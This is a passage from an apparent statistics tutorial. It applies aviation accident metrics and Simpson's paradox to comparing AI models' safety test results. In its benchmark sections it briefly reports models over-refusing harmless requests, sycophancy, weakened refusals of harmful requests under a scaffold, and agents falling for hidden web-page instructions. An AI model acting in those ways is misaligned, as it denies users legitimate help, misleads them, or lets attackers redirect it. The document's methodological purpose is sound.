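| What is counted | What it is divided by | Correlation with *Q* |
|---|---|---|
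| Deaths | Miles flown by passengers | 0.57 |
| Deaths | Passengers | 0.56 |
| Hull losses (aircraft destroyed or written off) | Departures | 0.56 |
| Deaths | Citizens | 0.53 |
| Fatal accidents | Departures | 0.41 |
| Fatal accidents | Hours flown | 0.35 |
| All accidents | Hours flown | −0.13 |
| All accidents | Departures | −0.18 |

The rates for all accidents perform worst, with a correlation of −0.18. Twenty yearly values are too few to show that years with more accidents are safer, but they are enough to rule out a strong positive correlation. Most accidents kill nobody, and crews handle some of them well. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and the pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip with no deaths. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the passengers fell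 by a factor of eight.

The correlations also weaken Barnett's case against hours. Replacing departures with flight hours changes them by only 0.05 or 0.06, whereas replacing fatal accidents with all accidents changes them from 0.41 to −0.18. Switching to hours probably makes little difference because average flight length in one country changes slowly, so hours and departures rise and fall together. The denominator matters far more when comparing flights of different lengths, such as those of a regional airline and a long-haul one.

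### Grades, rankings and chance

In 1997 the Air Travelers Association, a group based in Washington, issued safety report cards for the world's airlines. It calculated each score as

*S* = 100 − 10,000*Z* / *N*

where *Z* is the number of accidents with passenger deaths and *N* is the number of departures in thousands. A score of 90 or more earned an A, and anything below 60 an F.

The grades were unreliable even though they used the denominator Barnett favours. Barnett and Wang imagine two small airlines, each with 200,000 departures and 20 million passengers over the period. One has no fatal accidents, so it scores 100 and gets an A. The other has one accident that kills one passenger, so it scores 100 − 10,000/200, or 50, and gets an F. These airlines carry an average of 100 passengers per flight, so the death adds only about 0.01 to *V*. The failing airline's *Q* is therefore about 1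 in 20 million, which is three times better than the average for the big US airlines.

USAir made 19% of those big airlines' flights from 1987 to 1996 but had 53% of their total *V*, and its *Q* was about five times that of the others combined. Barnett and Wang tested whether chance could explain this. They assumed that all the airlines were equally safe, so that each airline's probability of having any given fatal accident equalled its share of flights. If so, the worst-hit airline would have a share of *V* as large as USAir's about 11% of the time. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they reject such an assumption, so the record gave no firm evidence that USAir was less safe. In the previous decade, USAir's *Q* had been about a fifth of the others'. The test does not prove that the airlines were equally safe, because a wide range of underlying rates could have produced so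 few accidents.

The same uncertainty affects trends, which a single year can reverse. The big airlines' *Q* was 60% higher in 1987–1996 than in the decade before, suggesting that flying had become less safe. If 1987, a very bad year, is counted in the earlier period instead, *Q* improves from 1 in 7 million to 1 in 10 million.

### The same airlines on the same routes

Barnett and Wang divided the world's airlines by home country into an "advanced world" of rich democracies and a "developing world", leaving out the former Soviet Union because its data were incomplete. On international flights, *Q* for developing-world airlines was seven times that for advanced-world airlines, a difference much too large to put down to chance. They then looked only at routes between the two groups of countries, such as Paris to Karachi, which airlines from both groups fly.

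| International jet flights, 1987–1996 | Advanced-world airlines | Developing-world airlines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.06 in 20 million, or 1 in 3 million | 21.3 in 8.5 million, or 1 in 400,000 |
| Routes between the two worlds | 4.03 in 2.5 million, or 1 in 600,000 | 4.98 in 3 million, or 1 in 600,000 |

The gap disappears on the shared routes, where the two groups have the same *Q*. The pooled figures differ largely because the airlines fly different mixes of routes. Only an eighth of the advanced-world airlines' international flights were on the shared routes. On the rest, *V* comes to 3.03 in 17.5 million flights, or about 1 in 6 million, so these airlines were roughly ten times safer there than on the shared routes. Barnett and Wang suggest that difficult flying conditions in poorer countries may endanger every airline that flies there.

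The evidence for equal safety is weaker than the matching figures suggest. One more crash without survivors would have raised the advanced-world airlines' *Q* on these routes by a quarter, and the numbers of flights are estimates. The same check is impossible for domestic flights, where the gap was sixteenfold, because the two groups had no domestic routes in common. These figures gave travellers a reason to prefer some destinations over others, but no reason to prefer either of two airlines for the same trip.

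### What the main publishers do now

The three main worldwide summaries now mainly report accidents per million flights. They come from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation; IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association; and Boeing. Their counts for 2025 still differ greatly.

| Publisher | Flights covered | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, aircraft over 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 | 387 |
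| IATA | Commercial flights including charter and cargo, aircraft of at least 5,700 kg | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| Boeing | Commercial jets over 27,216 kg, except those built in China or the former Soviet bloc | 36 | 3 | 67 on board |

Fatal accidents fell from ten to four by ICAO's count and rose from seven to eight by IATA's, partly because ICAO leaves out unscheduled flights. IATA counts fewer accidents overall because it generally requires either a death or major damage above a set cost. Boeing's count of 67 deaths excludes the year's worst crash, Air India 171, because the ICAO group that classifies accidents had not yet determined its cause when Boeing published. AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026) gives the toll as 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. ICAO includes all 260 in its rate of deaths per billion passengers, although the 19 on the ground were not passengers and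 so are not in the denominator.

The publishers also break down their figures differently. ICAO sorts accidents by type, such as loss of control or running off the runway. Boeing reports 251 passenger accidents and 54 cargo accidents for 2016–2025 but doesn't give the number of flights of each kind, so readers can't tell which is riskier. Boeing does calculate hull losses per million departures for each aircraft model.

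IATA gives separate rates for jets and turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. Its overall rate fell from 1.42 accidents per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025. The jet rate fell from 1.23 to 1.03, but the turboprop rate rose from 3.22 to 4.08. Turboprops make fewer than one flight in ten, so the overall rate fell even though theirs rose. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) also gives a rate of 0.98 for airlines that have passed its safety audit and 2.55 for other airlines. The other airlines mainly fly turboprops, so part of that gap may come from the aircraft. IATA therefore also compares the two groups' fatality risk separately for jets and turboprops.

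IATA's fatality risk is the Q-statistic, which IATA added to its reports in 2015 and calculates for crew as well as passengers. In one of its worked examples, four accidents in three million flights kill 0%, 100%, 50% and 50% of those aboard. These shares add up to 2, so the fatality risk is 0.67 per million flights. In another example, there are six accidents in three million flights, five of them fatal. This is more fatal accidents than in the first example, but the shares killed add up to only 1.5, so the fatality risk is lower, at 0.50 per million flights.

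People can easily confuse *Q* with a death toll. IATA's fatality risk nearly tripled in 2025, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. IATA illustrates the increase with Air India 171 and a mid-air collision near Washington, which together accounted for 77% of deaths on board. But a risk of 0.17 per million over 38.7 million flights implies a *V* of about 6.6, and those two crashes contributed only about 2. A cargo jet crash in Louisville that killed all three people aboard added as much to *V* as the Washington collision, which killed 64 people on the airliner. The Louisville crash also killed 11 people on the ground, whom *Q* excludes.

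The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* covers all US civil aviation in tables that currently run from 2005 to 2024, and also offers an interactive version. Because the scope is so broad, it is essential to separate the kinds of flying. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* puts US civil aviation deaths in 2024 at 321, none of them involving a scheduled commercial airline. It reports fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for each category of carrier, and the major airlines' rate was zero. The total alone would overstate the danger to airline passengers. In May 2026 the NTSB (2026) added the causes its investigators had identified to the interactive version, where users can already look up the phase of flight.

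### One measure or several

In 2007 Barnett criticised the NTSB for publishing a "smorgasbord" of measures and leaving readers to combine them. He argued that the measures rest on contradictory assumptions, so an overall impression drawn from all of them has no logical basis. If risk does not grow with distance, reporting a rate per mile alongside a rate per flight reintroduces the error of assuming that it does. He thought a statistician should pick the measure whose assumptions hold up best, which for a passenger's risk of death is *Q*.

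Barnett is right about blending measures, but a publisher can report several without blending them. In ICAO's figures for 2025, accidents per million departures fell by nearly 13% and fatal accidents by 60%, while deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. A single measure would have hidden this difference. An inspector looking for damaged aircraft and a passenger worried about dying need different measures, and Barnett allows that an aircraft insurer might care most about hull losses. If a publisher states beforehand which question each measure is for, nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

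### What carries over to AI tests

AI testers can choose a denominator the way aviation statisticians did, by looking at where failures begin. A coding agent might do serious damage only when it deploys its changes, once per task. If its tasks grow from 50 steps to 100, its failures per step will halve with no gain in safety, just as accidents per hour fall on longer flights. Its failures per deployment will stay the same. An agent that falls for hidden instructions on web pages is at risk on each page it reads, so its failures per task would rise simply because its tasks involved more browsing. Testers can tell which case applies by logging the step at which each failure began.

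The poor record of accident counts is also a reason to be wary of using minor failures to predict severe ones. Minor failures are easier to measure because they are more common, but a model that makes fewer small mistakes may still make as many disastrous ones. *Q*'s numerator is harder to copy for AI. A tester could record the share of a user's files that an agent destroyed, but there is no equivalent of the number of people on board when a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

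The analogy is weaker on exposure. Outsiders can count flights because each has a take-off and a landing, but conversations and agent tasks have no agreed start and end, and usually only the developer has the records. Aircraft also stay in service long enough to build up a history (one jet in Boeing's list of 2025 accidents was 46 years old), whereas developers often replace an AI model within months.

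The biggest difference between aviation and AI is the role of attackers, whom aviation statisticians exclude from their rates. Barnett excludes terrorism and other crimes, Boeing excludes sabotage and hijacking, and IATA treats deliberate violence as a matter of security rather than flight safety. Their rates cover equipment faults, bad weather and human error. Last year's rate is some guide to next year's because these hazards don't deliberately target the weakest aircraft. Someone attacking an AI system looks for the weakest pathway and may move to another as soon as the developer fixes it. Aviation's methods therefore suit accidental failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, much better than failures caused by an attacker trying to hijack the agent.

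## Testing whether pooling hides or reverses a difference

Pooling made two groups of airlines appear to differ widely in safety when they were equally safe on the routes they shared. It can also make the safer of two AI models look more dangerous. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests each on an old model and its replacement, divided between chat and agent tasks.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
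| Chat | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Agent tasks | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 5,000 (8%) |
| Pooled | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 440 of 10,000 (4.4%) |

The new model fails less often on both pathways, but its pooled failure rate is more than twice the current model's. A board that saw only the pooled rates would block the new model and keep the less safe one in service. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It occurs when a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses once the subgroups are pooled.

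A significance test would not show the board that the pooled comparison is misleading, because the pooled gap of 2.5 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. On the separate pathways, chance could easily explain the 0.2-point gap in chat, and the 2-point gap on agent tasks is borderline. Together these two gaps are reasonable evidence that the new model is safer, but they look much less certain than the pooled gap.

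### How the test mix produces a reversal

Let *a* be a model's failure rate in chat, *b* its rate on agent tasks, and *q* the share of its tests that are agent tasks. Its pooled rate, being a weighted average, is *a* + *q*(*b* − *a*). Write 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one. The new model is safer on both pathways but looks worse overall when

*a*₂ + *q*₂(*b*₂ − *a*₂) > *a*₁ + *q*₁(*b*₁ − *a*₁)

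even though *a*₂ < *a*₁ and *b*₂ < *b*₁. In the example the right-hand side is 1.9%, and the left-hand side is 0.8% plus *q*₂ times 7.2 points. The new model therefore looks worse as soon as agent tasks make up more than about 15% of its tests, and the company gave them 50%. With the old model's 10%, the new model would have scored 1.52%, a fifth lower than its predecessor. Better performance took 0.38 points off the pooled rate, and the change of mix added 2.88.

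A reversal can occur only if failure rates differ between pathways and the two models were tested on different mixes of pathways. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the paradox in medicine to the same combination, an overlooked confounding variable that is unevenly spread between the groups. If both models are tested on the same mix, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the pathway gaps, so a model that fails less often on every pathway must also fail less often overall. Even with different mixes, a reversal is impossible if the new model's highest pathway failure rate is below the old model's lowest. In the example, this would have been true if the new model's agent failure rate had been under 1%.

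The mix of tests often changes for good reasons. A company will test an agent more after launching it, or after finding problems with it in the last round of tests.

The pooled rate measures how often a model fails across a particular mix of uses, but it can mislead when comparing models used for different mixes. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives a similar example from population statistics. Sweden had a higher death rate than Costa Rica, 9.29 per thousand against 8.12, although Swedes were less likely to die at every age, because a larger share of its people were old. The 9.29 is useful for planning hospital beds but not for choosing where to grow old. Similarly, if half of all real use will be agent tasks, the company should prepare for the new model to fail in 4.4% of uses. The old model would fail in 5.5% of the same uses, so the 4.4% is no reason to keep the old model.

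### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

Drug researchers met this problem with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier trials) reported that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, pooled the patients from the 42 trials in that meta-analysis as if they had all taken part in a single trial.

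| | Heart attacks | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone | 86 | 15,556 | 0.55% |
| Control group | 72 | 12,277 | 0.59% |

On these totals the drug looks slightly protective. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a heart attack on the drug by the odds without it, is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.29), a 6% decrease in the odds. The meta-analysis instead compared the two groups within each trial and then combined the 42 comparisons, a method called stratifying. This gave an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98), a 43% increase in the odds from the same data.

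Simpson's paradox can arise even when, as here, researchers assign patients to the drug or the control group at random. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable within a trial, but not across trials. Some of the trials had tested the drug in several groups of patients, and the meta-analysis merged these, so the rosiglitazone group was often much larger than the control group. Many of these unbalanced trials were also short and saw few heart attacks. They added thousands of low-risk patients to the drug's total, while a large trial with many heart attacks had a large effect on the control group's total. The low-risk patients correspond to the easy tests in the AI example, and the drug group had more of them.

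Simple pooling was tempting because many trials had no heart attacks. The usual methods for combining odds ratios drop such trials, while pooling appears to keep their data. The standard checks for disagreement between trials did not reveal the problem because they measure whether the drug's effect varies, and the problem came from variation in group sizes and underlying risk.

Stratifying corrected the arithmetic but did not settle whether the drug was dangerous. A re-analysis that Rücker and Schumacher cite used several other stratified methods and found odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, given only 158 heart attacks in total. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warn in *Rosiglitazone* that results from trials with so few events can vary substantially with the choice of method. In September 2010 the European Medicines Agency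 recommended suspending the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted its use. The FDA began lifting its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher compared the pooled and stratified results of 157 other meta-analyses and found that the direction changed in nine, or 5.7%. The effect was not close to significant in any of the nine, so the change of direction meant little. This is reassuring about drug trials, which usually have groups of similar size, but less so about AI tests, because a new model's test suite is not usually designed to match the mix of tasks its predecessor faced.

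### When the split figure is the wrong one

So far the split figures have been the better guide, but splitting can also mislead. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight, and low-weight babies are more likely to die. Yet among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others. A reader could wrongly conclude from the split figures that smoking protects small babies.

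This happens because smoking is only one cause of low birth weight, and other causes, such as serious illness in the baby, are usually more dangerous. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking but otherwise healthy. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, the baby is small for another reason, which is more likely to be dangerous. Splitting by weight therefore compares babies made small by smoking with babies made small by more dangerous causes.

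The computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to split by when comparing two options. An analyst may split by a set of variables if the options affect none of them and the split blocks every indirect link between option and outcome that runs through a common cause. Birth weight fails the first condition because smoking lowers it. Pathway in the old-and-new-model example meets it because the test team assigned each test to chat or agent before either model responded. Pathway also affects the chance of failure, so if the analyst leaves it out, the way the team planned the tests distorts the comparison.

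Conversation length is the AI counterpart of birth weight. Suppose each model receives the same 10,000 requests, made up of 5,000 quick questions, 4,000 routine tasks and 1,000 difficult ones. The old model needs long conversations for both routine and difficult tasks. The new model finishes the routine tasks in a few turns.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) | 27 of 9,000 (0.3%) |
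| Long conversations | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| All conversations | 110 of 10,000 (1.1%) | 77 of 10,000 (0.77%) |

The new model is safer for every kind of request, even though it looks worse in short conversations and much worse in long ones. Failures fell from 10 to 9 on quick questions, from 40 to 18 on routine tasks and from 60 to 50 on difficult ones. The new model looks worse because routine tasks have moved from the long group to the short one. Adding them raises the short group's failure rate because they are riskier than quick questions, and removing them raises the long group's rate because they are safer than difficult tasks.

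As in the table for chat and agent tests, one model is ahead in both rows and behind in the total. The split rows gave the right comparison in that table, but here the total does. You can't determine which to use from the counts alone, because it depends on how the tests ended up in their groups.

Analysts can apply Pearl's first condition by asking whether a test would be in the same group if the other model had taken it. Groups based on language, kind of harm or prewritten attack prompts meet this condition, but groups based on the number of turns, the number of tool calls or whether the model refused may not. A failure rate per answered request violates the condition because refusals determine which requests are counted. If a model learns to refuse obviously harmful requests but still answers some subtle ones, its failure rate per answer can rise even though it gives fewer dangerous answers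 in total.

In real use, even the pathway can depend on the model. If the new model is so good at agent tasks that customers bring it work they would never have given the old one, the release changes the mix of pathways. To estimate how many extra failures the release will cause, a board should then include failures on that new work. It should still split the results by pathway to judge whether the model is safer at a given task. Given both results, the board may decide to release the model but limit how many customers can use the agent.

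Software can search for splits that change a comparison, but it can't determine whether those splits are credible. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, review earlier programs that look for reversals in data and object that most ignore cause and effect. Their program divides the data into groups in which the options being compared were applied to similar cases. It assumes the user has already removed unsuitable variables, such as birth weight. For AI tests, someone who knows how the team assigned the tests should decide which variables are unsuitable.

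### What pooling has hidden in AI tests

Studies of AI models more often find a bad result hidden inside a good average than a full reversal. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to show less gender bias, then checked whether other biases had changed using BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while the rest give enough information to identify the right person.

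After the training, pooled accuracy improved for every model on every kind of bias. The results on physical appearance look very different when the two halves are reported separately. These are error rates before and after the training, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31.3% → 24.9% | 11.2% → 22.3% | 52.7% → 27.5% |
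| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% → 34.3% | 42.4% → 56.7% | 32.1% → 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.5% → 19.4% | 11.9% → 14.3% | 33.1% → 24.4% |

A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model picked someone without grounds, and Mistral did so about twice as often after the training. The models may have become more likely to name a person in general, which would raise accuracy when the text supports an answer and lower it when the text is ambiguous. A company that screens job applicants should care more about the ambiguous half, because an application rarely proves who would do the job badly.

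This result is better described as masking than as Simpson's paradox, the term Paraschou and colleagues connect it to. The questions stayed half ambiguous and half clear, so a change in the mix could not have caused a reversal. Performance got worse on one half and improved by more on the other, so the average showed only a net improvement. Averaging across kinds of bias would also have hidden the problem, because mean accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about three points for each model.

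The size of the increase in errors also depends on the denominator. The published counts imply that answers in an unusable format were excluded, and before the training Mistral gave usable answers to only 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions on appearance. If unusable answers count as errors, its error rate rose from 14.7% to 22.3%, an increase of 7.6 points instead of 11. Qwen's result deserves less weight because its increase amounts to 19 questions and at least one of its published significance values is impossible (a probability of 1.611). It is also unclear from the errors whether the models chose the stereotyped person or the other one.

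*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger test. A scaffold is software that wraps a model, for instance by giving it tools or calling it several times on parts of a task. Gringras ran six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. Map-reduce cut the pooled share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%.

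Map-reduce changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in opposite directions for different models. On the same questions, the share of responses that resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Across the five models, it went from 33.8% to 34.2%, so a company using Opus could not have seen the drop from the average.

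Masking can be more serious within a single benchmark. One of the four contains 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. Judging by the published totals, map-reduce raised Llama 4's score on this benchmark from about 82% to about 91%. But the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, so it failed to refuse 21 of them instead of 7. The model had become more willing to answer both kinds of request, which raised its overall score because three quarters of the requests were harmless.

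### When models change places between tests

In Gringras's results, the ranking of models also changes from one benchmark to another. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy 42.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Llama 4. On the benchmark of harmless and harmful requests, the published figures imply that Llama 4 scored about 82% and GPT-5.2 about 55%. GPT-5.2 scored lower mainly because it refused 57% of the harmless requests, which annoys users but endangers few of them. The benchmarks measure different qualities, and a model can be cautious without being frank. The change in ranking is not an example of Simpson's paradox, because it does not come from pooling results.

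Even the same questions can rank models differently when their format changes. Gringras gave five models 70 sycophancy questions, both as multiple choice and in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on multiple choice to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus scored higher on the open-ended version, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the judge may account for part of the reversal. Format also explains some of the harm from map-reduce, which often passed on parts of a question without the answer options. In a check on two benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety for four of five models and none for Llama 4.

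*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early account of the study, made the stronger claim that safety rankings "reverse completely" with the choice of benchmark. The October figures don't support that, because Opus 4.6 came first or close to first throughout. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The early account gave 0.000, and the October paper gives 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With only five models and four benchmarks, the interval is too wide to tell whether a combined score is worthless or very good. That uncertainty is reason enough not to base a release decision on a combined score, but it doesn't prove that every combined score must fail.

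The study contains something close to a true reversal. Its overall scores without a scaffold are 89.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 85.2% for Opus 4.6, so Gemini looks safer. But Gringras discarded Gemini's sycophancy results because the provider had served a different version of the model. Gemini's score therefore covers three benchmarks, while Opus's includes a fourth on which every model did poorly. On the three benchmarks both models took, Opus scored about 94% and appears to have been ahead on each. Gringras states that Gemini's score leaves out sycophancy, but a reader who copied only the two totals would wrongly rank Gemini above Opus. Opus's lead also needs independent confirmation, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6.

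These cases call for different responses, so a reviewer has to work out which one applies.

| Pattern | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reversal | One model is ahead on every pathway and behind in the total, and the mixes differ | Old and new model | Compare both models on one mix |
| Masking | The total improves while at least one pathway gets worse, even with the same mix | Llama 4 and harmful requests | Report the pathway that got worse |
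| Different tests | The ranking changes with the benchmark, format or scoring | GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 | Keep the results apart and explain what each test measures |

### A checking procedure

The check takes a few minutes if the counts are available. A reviewer who can't get them should treat the pooled comparison as unproven.

1. Write down the failures, the tests and the share of all tests for each model on each pathway. Remove any test that only one model took, and confirm that both models faced the same format, number of attempts and scoring.

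2. Ask of each proposed split whether a test would have landed in the same group with the other model. If the answer is no, as with conversation length, don't use that split to compare the models. Look for the causes that existed before the model responded, such as the difficulty of the request.

3. Compare the direction of the pooled difference with the direction on each pathway. If the pathways agree with one another and the total disagrees, the test mix has reversed the comparison. Recalculate the new model's pooled rate with the old model's mix, which in the opening example turns 4.4% into 1.52%. The choice of a permanent set of weights can wait until this is done.

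4. Look for any pathway that got worse, even if the total and the mix give no cause for concern. Do this within benchmarks as well, and always separate failures to refuse harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

5. Check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. A change of sign between two tiny differences is no more alarming here than in the nine meta-analyses.

6. Split once more by the most plausible remaining cause, such as language or difficulty, and see whether the conclusion survives. If it changes, give the decision-maker both results and the reason for preferring one. If every pathway points the same way as the total, the pooled comparison has the right direction, although its size still depends on the mix.

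## Weighting pathways to match real use, and handling pathways with few tests

Recalculating the new model's failure rate with the old model's mix of tests lowered it from 4.4% to 1.52%. This method is called direct standardisation, and statisticians have used it since 1841 to compare death rates between populations with different age profiles, such as those of Sweden and Costa Rica. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the weights and deciding what to do with a pathway that has hardly any tests are harder.

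### How direct standardisation works

Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, explain the method for US health statisticians. For two AI models, the steps are:

1. Sort both models' tests into the same pathways and calculate the failure rate on each.
2. Choose one set of weights that add up to 100%, such as each pathway's share of real use.
3. Multiply each model's pathway-specific rates by those weights and add up the results.

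The standardised rate *R* follows the formula for the pooled rate, with a fixed weight *W*ᵢ in place of each pathway's share of the tests:

*R* = Σ *W*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

The old model failed in 1% of chat tests and 10% of agent tests, and the new one failed in 0.8% and 8%. If agent tasks make up a quarter of real use, the standardised rates are 3.25% for the old model and 2.6% for the new one. The new model's standardised rate is a fifth lower whatever the weights, because its failure rate is a fifth lower on both pathways.

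Curtin and Klein stress that a standardised rate is an artificial figure, useful only for comparison with another rate that uses the same weights. But if the weights match real use, the rate is also useful on its own, and the same is true of a pooled rate.

They also advise against standardising when the groups' trends conflict. US cancer death rates were falling among younger people and rising among older ones, so standardising to a young population gave a small increase or even a decline, while standardising to an older one gave a much larger increase. Neither result was more correct, and the honest course was to report the age groups separately.

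A variant called indirect standardisation helps when a model has too few failures to give a reliable rate on each pathway. It applies a reference model's rates to the new model's tests. At the old model's rates, the new model's 5,000 chat tests and 5,000 agent tests would have produced 50 + 500 = 550 failures. The new model had 440, which is 80% of that. The only data needed from the new model are its total number of failures and its number of tests on each pathway.

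### Where the weights come from

| Source of weights | Question it fits | What it assumes | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | How often will ordinary use go wrong? | Logs sort uses into the right pathways, and future use resembles past use | New products, customers or prices |
| Expected harmful requests | How often will the model help someone do harm? | The developer can estimate how many harmful requests each pathway gets, including those it missed | Attackers changing pathway |
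| Severity | Where will most of the damage come from? | Different harms fit on one scale | New abilities that make a failure costlier |
| Equal weights | Does the model do well across the board? | Every pathway matters equally, and the division into pathways is sensible | A change in how the pathways are divided |

Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for a set of weights taken from real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to calculate overall reliability, multiplying each subdomain's reliability by its share of use and adding the results.

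The first two sources are easy to confuse. Suppose 80% of a company's traffic comes through its programming interface, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 20% comes through its chat site, where one in 1,000 is. The interface then receives 29% of the harmful requests, so weighting by traffic would give the interface nearly three times the weight it should have in an estimate of misuse.

Severity weighting multiplies each pathway's share of use by its failure rate and by how much harm a failure there causes. The result is expected harm, so calling it a failure rate would mislead. For a product that hasn't launched yet, calculating the comparison under several plausible forecasts of use is better than weighting pathways equally, although equal weights need no data. If the ranking is the same under every forecast, the choice of forecast has little effect on the comparison.

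Weights for attackers also become outdated when a new model makes one pathway much easier to exploit. Attackers will probably move to that pathway, and a standardised rate that uses the old weights will then be too low.

### Two Claude models and one unknown share

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a comparison that depends on how the pathways are weighted. Anthropic sent single harmful requests to its models through the bare API, the interface that software developers use, and through claude.ai, the consumer chat site. The API requests had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), while claude.ai has one with safety instructions. The failure rates below are 100% minus the published rates of harmless responses.

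| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare API | 5.33% | 3.66% |
| claude.ai | 0.47% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 is worse on the API and better on the site. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that arrive by the bare API, with the rest arriving through claude.ai. The standardised rates, in per cent, are

Fable 5.1: 5.33*a* + 0.47(1 − *a*) = 0.47 + 4.86*a*

Opus 5: 3.66*a* + 1.46(1 − *a*) = 1.46 + 2.20*a*

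Fable 5.1 has the lower failure rate when the API's share of harmful requests, *a*, is below about 37% (0.47 + 4.86*a* < 1.46 + 2.20*a*). If that share is 10%, Fable 5.1 fails on 0.96% of harmful requests and Opus 5 on 1.68%. Equal weights set *a* at 50%, where Opus 5 has the lower rate, at 2.56% compared with 2.90% for Fable 5.1.

Curtin and Klein would refuse to standardise in this situation, and a single standardised rate would be arbitrary. The break-even share is more useful because a board then only has to find out whether the actual share is above or below it. Anthropic could probably estimate from its own records whether the actual share is nearer 10% or 80%, and either answer would settle the comparison.

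The 37% break-even share is uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 on the API and ±0.16 for Opus 5. If these errors are independent, the API gap could be between about 0.9 and 2.4 points, and the break-even share between 29% and 52%.

The algebra also rests on several assumptions:

- Both models would receive the same share of harmful requests by each route.
- Real harmful requests resemble the test prompts, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.
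- No third route matters. Many businesses that use the API add a system prompt of their own, and these tests don't measure how well such prompts work.
- The extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, which it left out of these tests, would not change the comparison.
- Every failure is equally bad.

The last assumption is doubtful. Most of the API gap comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. A reviewer who discounted half the API gap for this reason would get a break-even share of 54%.

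Attackers could push the API share the other way. Fable 5.1 fails about 11 times as often on the bare API as on claude.ai, so anyone who knows this and can get API access has a reason to switch, though a curious teenager on the chat site probably won't. The API share may therefore stay well below 37% for casual misuse but approach 100% for determined misuse, and Opus 5 is safer when the share is that high.

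### Road type and Tesla's crash rates

Car makers had a similar public dispute over weights. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars driven manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Up to March 2021, the crash rate per mile averaged 43% lower with Autopilot. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on fast roads. One study of Tesla owners found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of other miles.

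Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, put both on the same mix of roads. Tesla had not published crash rates by road type, so Goodall borrowed a ratio from a large study of American drivers, who had 2.01 times as many serious or police-reportable crashes per mile off freeways as on them. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *x* is its freeway rate, then

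0.93*x* + 0.07 × 2.01*x* = 23.9

which gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. American drivers as a whole do 28% of their miles on freeways. With that weight, Autopilot's rate becomes 38.6. The rate for manual driving barely moves, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one.

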